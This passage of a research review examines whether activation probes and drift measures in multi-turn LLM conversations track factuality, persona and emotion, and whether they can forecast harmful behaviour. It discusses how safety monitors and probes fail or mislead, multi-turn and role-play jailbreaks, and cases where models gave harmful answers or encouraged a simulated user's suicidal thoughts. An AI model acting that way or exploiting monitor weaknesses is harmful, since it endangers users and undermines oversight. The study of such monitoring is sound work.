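The self-critical turn is more ambiguous. A critic should reject the chakra claims completely, yet the margin stayed below zero. Perhaps one turn was not enough to change the role fully, or the earlier claims kept affecting the model after its role changed. The researchers also cite the similarity between replayed and on-policy conversations as evidence for role-play, but a model persuaded by the text would show the same similarity.

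Any belief formed in this way would also be temporary, because a new conversation starts from an empty context with the same weights, so the original answers return. Training can have more lasting effects. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes work by Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that further training can implant beliefs that behave much like real knowledge, although beliefs that contradict basic facts remain brittle. To test whether a belief lasts within a conversation, researchers could give the model a new role and a task that depends on the disputed claim without mentioning it. If the model still relied on the claim, role-play would be a less convincing explanation.

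The remaining possibility is that the probe no longer measures factuality. Its output can't have become noise, because it still separated factual from false answers to the generic questions in the same conversations. Noise would also give a topical margin close to zero, but the margin was clearly negative.

But a reversed score can come from a limitation of the probe rather than a change in the model's role or beliefs. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions. Between layers 4 and 10, the AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, which means the probes scored the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. In the middle layers, they ranked the negated statements correctly. Negation is unlikely to explain the reversals in Gemma, because the wording of the questions stayed the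 same, but the example shows that a probe can be almost perfect on one kind of text and systematically wrong on another.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that finds a direction without labels by looking for consistent scores on a question's two possible answers. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90 per cent of held-out generic questions correctly in an empty context. After a long conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance even on generic questions. The probes most likely failed, rather than the model, since the model still answered 95 per cent of the generic questions correctly.

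The chakra questions can't show whether a direction represents factuality or the answer the assistant would now give, because the model answered all of them wrongly and the two are always opposite. Training a new probe inside the conversation wouldn't help, since it could learn the model's answer and reverse the sign. The consciousness questions are more useful because the model still answered over a third of them correctly. If the reversal appeared only on the questions it got wrong, the probe would be tracking the model's answers. If it appeared on all of them, the probe would be responding to something else, such as the topic.

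### What a frozen probe follows

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, examined a similar problem with a probe for correctness. Language models gave short answers to trivia questions, and Tran trained a logistic regression to predict whether each answer was correct from the top-layer activations averaged over that answer. After the user sent a second message, Tran applied the probe to the new answer without retraining it.

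The second message asked again, agreed with the answer, or disputed it and supplied a correct or an incorrect alternative. In Qwen2.5-7B, 65 of 200 answers changed from wrong to right when the message supplied the correct answer, compared with two when it agreed and none when it asked again.

A probe that measured correctness should score a wrong answer about the same when the model repeats it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose by an average of 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the user asked again and the answer stayed wrong. It also rose when the model switched to the correct answer and fell when the model switched away from it. Tran concludes that in this model the score tracks whether an answer persists. The study includes no steering, so this is only a correlation.

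The result doesn't hold for every model. When Tran tested the probes only on questions they had not been trained on, the score rose by 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 in Llama-3-8B. The rise in Qwen2-7B was too small to distinguish from zero, and the score fell in Mistral-7B and Phi-4.

Tran compared the probe with three other measures of confidence in Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows each measure's AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, before and after the user argued for a wrong alternative.

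| Measure | First answer | After persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Probability of "true" when asked to judge the answer | 0.852 | 0.862 |

After the conversation changed, the probe became much less useful, but the model's judgment of its own answer was as informative as before, so the information needed to recognise a wrong answer was still available.

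Some errors late in a conversation have causes other than the conversation. Qwen2.5-7B repeated its mistake on 81 of the questions when the user asked again. Starting a fresh chat corrected none of them, which suggests that these errors came from the model's weights. Gemma's errors about chakras were different, since it had answered most of those questions correctly in an empty context.

### Probes that still work in later turns

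Some probes still work well in ordinary conversation. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built probes for four concepts they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They found each probe's direction by comparing activations on responses the model wrote under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. Each was a single response with no earlier conversation.

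They then checked whether the probes worked in ten-turn conversations between each model and a simulated user. At a chosen turn, they had the model rewrite its response to be, for example, as happy or as sad as possible. They removed this instruction from the context before reading the activations, so the probe couldn't score the instruction itself.

In turns 2 to 10, the happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive response got the higher score on average in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was statistically significant in 31. For wellbeing, the median gap was 3.1 standard deviations of the ordinary scores. The interest and impulsivity probes separated the responses less well in later turns than in the first, but they still worked.

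This is compatible with the results for Gemma 3 27B, because the probes were tested on different tasks. Martorell and Bianchi tested whether their probes could detect a tone that was present in the response, in conversations about everyday subjects such as meal planning. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether their probe could classify a one-word answer ("Yes" or "No") after the assistant had spent several turns making claims that bear on the question. Martorell and Bianchi also note that their probes may measure the emotion a response expresses rather than an underlying state. Running their test after conversations as unusual as the one about chakras would be informative.

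Their study also supports Lampinen and colleagues' worry that asking a question might affect the measurement. They compared activations at the start of the model's reply to a rating question, such as how happy it is, with those at the start of its reply to the user's actual next message. The probe scores differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last response shifted the scores just as much, so the effect doesn't depend on mentioning feelings.

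Lampinen and colleagues' margin is partly protected from this problem because the same question precedes both answers, so any shift they share cancels out. The margin would still change if the question altered the distance between the answers or their order.

Training a probe on later turns is another way to deal with drift. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) did this for underspecified requests, which lack information needed to answer them. The direction fitted on multi-turn conversations was 57 to 81 degrees away from the space of directions found for single requests, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap. Probes trained on the conversations reached an AUROC of 0.925 to 0.935.

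Much of that performance came from information that is also in the text. A classifier using only the words of the user's messages reached 0.91. When the researchers compared conversations at the same turn, the classifier scored 0.79, about as well as the probes.

### Structures learned within the context

A model can also form new representations from its context alone. Park and colleagues (2025) devised a task in which common words such as "city" and "wing" stand for places on a hidden grid. The model reads a random walk, a long sequence in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. The words' usual meanings are unrelated to their positions, so the model has to infer the layout from the walk.

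In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated this with three sizes of Gemma 3 and with OLMo 2 13B, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. For each word, they averaged the activations over a stretch of the walk. They then measured how close neighbouring words were:

normalised energy = (sum of squared distances between neighbours) / (sum of squared distances between all pairs)

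Suppose three words lie on a line in the order A, B, C. If their activations are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, the energy is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 4), or 0.33. If they are 0, 2 and 1, it is (4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 1), or 0.83, because B is now further from A than C is. The energy generally fell as the models read more of the walk, so the activations came to reflect the hidden layout. In some cases this structure later weakened.

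The researchers then tested whether the models could use what they had represented. When the walk was in the assistant's own turn, the models reliably continued it with a neighbouring word. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply. The models represented the layout at least as clearly in the second case, so a poorer representation can't explain the difference.

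In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models did poorly, with best results of around 40 per cent correct, on 4-by-4 grids. For a rule that moves only one place, choosing any neighbour seen in the walk would be right 33 per cent of the time on such a grid. That shortcut doesn't work for the two-place rule, so 40 per cent on that rule suggests that some models made limited use of the layout.

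The models were usually much more accurate when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, and some exceeded 75 per cent on the smaller grid. They could therefore often learn the rule but had trouble applying it to a layout they had inferred.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* if researchers can decode it but the model doesn't use it in its response. The words' representations reflected the layout less clearly in the examples of the rule than in the walk. This suggests a more specific explanation, that the structure may have been present at earlier positions but not fully carried over to the positions where the model needed it. A probe applied only to the walk would miss this problem.

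Four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models tested applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size. Because these models' activations are not public, the researchers can't tell whether the models failed because they lacked a representation or because they couldn't use the one they had.

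## Does drift predict what the model says or does next?

Several measures of drift correlate with what a model does later in a conversation, but it is much less clear that they predict it better than the text does. When a user starts to talk about despair, both the model's activations and its replies change, so the two can correlate even if the activations add nothing to what a reader already knows from the conversation.

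### What a fair test needs

To test whether drift predicts behaviour, researchers have to record the activations before the model writes the response they want to predict. Lampinen and colleagues found that factuality margins changed together with Gemma's accuracy, for example, but they measured both at the same points in the conversation, so the result wasn't a forecast. Researchers should sample several fresh rollouts from the model under study at each point. The forecast also has to be more accurate than one based only on the text, including all the earlier turns.

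Without that last comparison, the topic alone can create a correlation between drift and harmful replies. Suppose a model has 1,000 conversations about coding and 1,000 about emotional problems. The drift score gets high in 100 of the coding conversations and 900 of the emotional ones. Whatever the drift score, the model gives a harmful reply in 1 per cent of the coding conversations and 10 per cent of the emotional ones.

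| Conversations | Harmful replies after low drift | Harmful replies after high drift |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9 of 900 | 1 of 100 |
| Emotional problems | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 |
| All | 19 of 1,000 | 91 of 1,000 |

Overall, harmful replies are nearly five times as common after high drift as after low drift, but within each topic they are equally common after both. A monitor using only the topic would predict harm better than one using the drift score, because drift is an imperfect sign of the topic. Researchers can check whether topic explains the link between drift and harm by comparing conversations on the same topic, or by testing whether adding the drift score improves a text-based forecast.

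The rate of drift can differ greatly between topics. In the 449 sessions studied in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), the odds that an assistant's behaviour drifted were 3.2 to 35.8 times higher in sessions on physical wellness than in the five other types. The share of drifting turns in physical wellness sessions rose from 3 per cent in the first tenth of the session to a peak of 38 per cent about two thirds of the way through. In sessions about the person's past, it never exceeded 6 per cent. A probe could predict much of this drift by detecting the type of session and how long it had been going on.

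### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual character as an assistant. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. Each model wrote 1,200 responses per role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the response tokens. The direction is the average activation for the ordinary assistant minus the average for the roles the model played fully.

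They then had each model talk to another language model that played the user, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of four subject areas. When the user wanted help with code or writing, the projection on the axis stayed within the assistant's usual range. It fell much lower when the user worked through emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. The pattern held for all three models and with three simulated users.

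To find out what moved the projection, the researchers embedded 15,000 user messages and used each embedding to predict the projection of the model's next response. R² was between 0.53 and 0.77, but only 0.10 when they used the same embeddings to predict the change from the previous response. The latest message therefore largely determines where the next response falls on the axis, as one would expect if the topic drives the drift.

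The low figure for the change might suggest an internal process that the text doesn't reveal, but it can arise without one. The change depends on two messages, and the embedding covers only the second. Suppose the latest message accounts for a share r of the variance in the projection, the rest is independent noise, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of c. For a linear predictor that sees only the latest message,

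R² for the change = r(1 − c)² / (2(1 − rc))

With r = 0.65 and c = 0.55, this gives 0.10, even though only the messages and noise affect the projection in this example. A predictor given both messages would do much better.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues measured harmful behaviour. They paired each of the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions, which gave 2,750 first turns. After each one, they asked 440 harmful questions, each as a separate second turn, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. Another language model judged the answers. The further the first response was from the assistant end of the axis, the more of the 440 answers were harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The response's position on the axis accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in the rate of harmful answers.

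This experiment meets two of the conditions for a fair test, because the projection is measured before the behaviour and the model writes its own answers. But it doesn't compare the projection with predictions made from the text alone, even though the text is very informative here. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the ordinary assistant, yet the demon gave harmful answers more often. A reader could predict that difference from the word "demon" in the system prompt, but not from the projection.

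The projection may be more useful for recognising safe contexts, since harmful answers very rarely followed responses near the assistant end. The experiment provides little evidence about gradual drift, because the model had its role from the start.

Both results use activations from the model's responses, not from the prompt alone. The study of user messages averages the projection over the response that follows the message, and the study of harmful questions averages it over the response to the previous question. A forecast made before generation would instead use the activation after the harmful question to predict the chance of a harmful answer to that question. The average over 440 questions can't show which ones the model will answer.

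There is better evidence that the axis affects behaviour. Lu and colleagues tried *activation capping*, which prevents the projection from falling below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the axis. Suppose v has length one and τ is 5. If the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

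The researchers applied the cap at every token, in 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama. They tested it on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) that assign the model a role. The cap reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. For conversations that drift gradually, the researchers report only case studies. In one, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping made its replies less harmful.

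### Drift measured in behaviour alone

Researchers can also measure drift without activations. *SPASM* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated person answers the same questions at set points in a conversation. The test measures how far the text embeddings of the answers move from those at the start.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studied 20-turn debates between language models on 20 controversial topics. Ko and Geiping embedded each response and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started out similar to those of other models but ended in a region typical of that model. Researchers could subtract topic averages from activations too. This removes any constant effect of the topic, but not the effect of a topic that makes conversations more heated with every turn.

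In the largest behavioural test, *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions of people working with AI agents, mostly on software. They copied each session at several points, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded it, so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. One question was which programming language the model liked best.

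Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed personal preferences scored high, and one that simply chose Python scored low. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

In one check on Claude Haiku 4.5, the averages were 2.28 and 1.38, a gap of 0.90. In a comparison of 23 models on one session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. The next table shows how early the gap appeared in four Claude models. Each value is based on 25 answers per condition, so differences of a few tenths could be due to chance.

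| Agent steps so far | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 had drifted after a single step, while Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift. Across all 57 sessions, tested on Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. The care assistant's drift peaked much later, so conversation length alone is a poor predictor of how far a model has drifted.

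The history of the particular session mattered little. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects produced almost the same gap as the real one. A text classifier that recognised ordinary coding work might therefore predict much of this drift. The drift also need not come from the model's own earlier behaviour, because all 23 models in the comparison read a session that Claude had helped to write.

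The effect depends on which judge scores the answers. Across the 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.17 with the main judge but −0.12 with a GPT model as judge. The gap also varies widely among recent models. It was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

A drift gap on one kind of question doesn't predict every other behaviour. Claude models that had read the session were more likely to break an instruction to output a single command with no introduction. But their answers to simple factual questions stayed the same, as did their responses when the instruction specified the exact output.

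Ding and colleagues also tested whether the Assistant Axis tracks this drift. Qwen 3 32B's projection onto the axis had fallen after a coding session, so they steered the model back along the axis at layer 32 while it answered. The projection recovered, but the score for the model's answers ended 0.24 points lower. A monitor that tracked only the projection would have wrongly indicated that the model had returned to its usual assistant behaviour.

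Capping may have succeeded where Ding and colleagues' steering failed because the two studies measured different behaviours. The axis may affect whether a model plays a harmful character without affecting whether it admits to liking Python. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the difference, since Lu and colleagues also got fewer harmful answers by steering at a single middle layer. The negative result is tentative because Ding and colleagues used only four steering strengths, including zero, and didn't check whether steering made the text less fluent.

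### Emotion vectors just before the response

In some chat formats, the last token before the response is the colon after "Assistant". Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues tested whether the activation at this token predicts the emotional tone of Claude Sonnet 4.5's response (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed components that varied strongly in emotionally neutral text.

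They then took eight prompts for which a good reply should express a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Claude wrote 20 tokens in reply to each. The projections at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average projections over the reply, compared with 0.59 for those at the end of the user's message. The activations had therefore moved towards the tone of the reply before Claude wrote any of it.

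This is the most direct evidence that a reading taken just before a response can reveal something about that response. But the response was measured by another set of projections, not by rating its text. The published replies have a fitting tone, such as concern about the cryptocurrency, but eight prompts is a very small sample.

Part of the correlation may also reflect how Claude typically replies, whatever the prompt. The projection for "loving" was higher at the colon than at the end of the user's message for all eight prompts. If the correlation pools all the emotions and prompts, a shared pattern like this would raise the correlation without predicting anything specific to a prompt. Subtracting each emotion's average over the prompts would show how much correlation remains without the shared pattern.

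Some of the other tests control the topic well. In one pair of prompts, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more, and only the dose differs (1,000 or 8,000 milligrams). At the colon, the projection for "terrified" was clearly higher in late layers for the dangerous dose. A classifier that recognised only the topic would not distinguish the two prompts, but a competent reader would.

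The researchers also compared emotions with preferences. They asked Claude to choose between activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, and compared the scores for "A" and "B" as the next token. From these choices they calculated an Elo rating for each activity, the kind used to rank chess players. They then asked how Claude would feel about each activity and recorded the activations on the words that described it. The correlation with the ratings was 0.71 for the "blissful" projection and −0.74 for the "hostile" projection.

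These correlations could easily come from the wording. Helping someone defraud elderly people was rated 583 and being trusted with something important was rated 2,465, an order most readers would guess. The study has no text-only predictor for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the activations add any information beyond the wording.

Steering gives better evidence. The researchers added emotion directions to the model's activations for half of the activities and left the activations unchanged for the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an option that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77 per cent after the increase and 15 per cent after the decrease. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with each emotion had a correlation of 0.85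 with that emotion's original correlation with the ratings.

The steering acted only on words in the prompt, so it couldn't have worked by altering a response the model was already writing. That makes it a cleaner test of the prompt's activations than the tool-call experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues, who kept steering throughout the response. But the test measured only the relative probability of two letters, so it doesn't show what Claude would do if someone gave it one of these tasks.

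Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a lasting mood. The projections followed whichever emotion was relevant at each token. For example, when a text mentioned one person after another, the emotion in the activations changed to match each person.

They tried to train a probe to identify a speaker's underlying emotion, using dialogues in which the speaker sometimes hid it or talked about something else. The probe identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7 per cent for random guessing. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents had little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues.

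A curve of emotion scores over a conversation may reflect what each turn is about rather than a state that builds up. Even when the score is low, an earlier emotion may still affect what the model does, because the model can retrieve it from the cache.

### Warning before a conversation goes wrong

A safety monitor needs to give its warning in time. In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Their detector reads Qwen2.5-7B's activations after each user message, before the model replies. It adds up how much each turn's risk exceeds the average for harmless conversations, and predicts how the risk will develop over the next few turns.

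The researchers included harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks to prevent the detector from relying on the topic. On three benchmarks, the detector's first warning came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first harmful reply, earlier than the warnings from eight other methods.

The comparison doesn't show that the advantage comes from the activations, because this detector accumulated evidence over the whole conversation while the competing text classifiers classified each turn separately. A text classifier that also accumulated evidence might have detected the attack early too. The conversations also appear to come from existing collections rather than being newly generated by Qwen, so a harmful reply in the data may not be one Qwen would have written.

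If a model breaks its instructions suddenly, there may be little drift to detect beforehand. An informal exploratory experiment used 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 14 in which the model had to avoid contractions such as "don't" and 12 that tested safety instructions. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and in 20 of those the change was sharp, most often around turn 10.

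The first violation of a no-contractions rule will look sudden even if the probability of a violation has risen slowly from 1 to 30 per cent, because each reply either contains a contraction or doesn't. Sampling many rollouts at each turn would show whether the probability itself had jumped.

Activations from two layers predicted whether the model would eventually break its instructions with 85.7 per cent accuracy, and activations at turn 5 did so with 71.4 per cent. These figures match 12 and 10 correct predictions out of the 14 dialogues about contractions. The model broke the rule in nine of those dialogues, so always predicting a violation would have been right nine times, only one fewer than the forecast at turn 5. With 80 layers to choose from and so few dialogues, chance could produce even the higher figure. The 12 safety dialogues cannot test the predictions, because the model broke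 its instructions in all of them.

### Showing drift scores to users

Some researchers already show users activation scores as a guide to a chatbot's behaviour. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a display for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with scores for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. Each score is the projection of the activation at the last prompt token onto a direction for the trait, so the display can change before the reply appears.

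In one experiment, 246 people each chatted with the model for ten minutes and then rated its traits. One group saw no scores, another saw scores based only on the system prompt, and a third saw scores that changed with every turn. The ratings of people who saw scores were 0.36 standard deviations closer to the model's average activation scores than the ratings of people who saw none. Ratings were also 0.32 standard deviations closer with the changing scores than with the fixed ones.

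The researchers judged participants' answers against the same activation scores that the display showed, so the experiment shows that people learn something about those scores from the display. The researchers reply that participants had to combine the scores over a whole conversation instead of copying one reading. But the combined figure is still an average of the same scores, which may or may not describe how the model behaved.

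The validation has a similar gap, because the researchers didn't check the activation scores against independent ratings of the model's replies. They compared the scores with system prompts that asked for a trait at ten different levels, and a linear fit between scores and levels had an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait. This shows that the scores follow the instructions in the prompt, which a program could also read from the text.

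One participant expected an empathetic chatbot, rating it 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, then lowered the rating to −0.4 after watching the display. The model's average empathy score was −0.46, so the study counts the revised rating as a success. Another participant ignored the display, read the replies and gave the chatbot the maximum rating for empathy. Its average score was −0.38, so the study counts that rating as a large error, although the researchers acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. If independent readers also found those replies kind, the participant would have been right about the chatbot's behaviour and the display would have been misleading.
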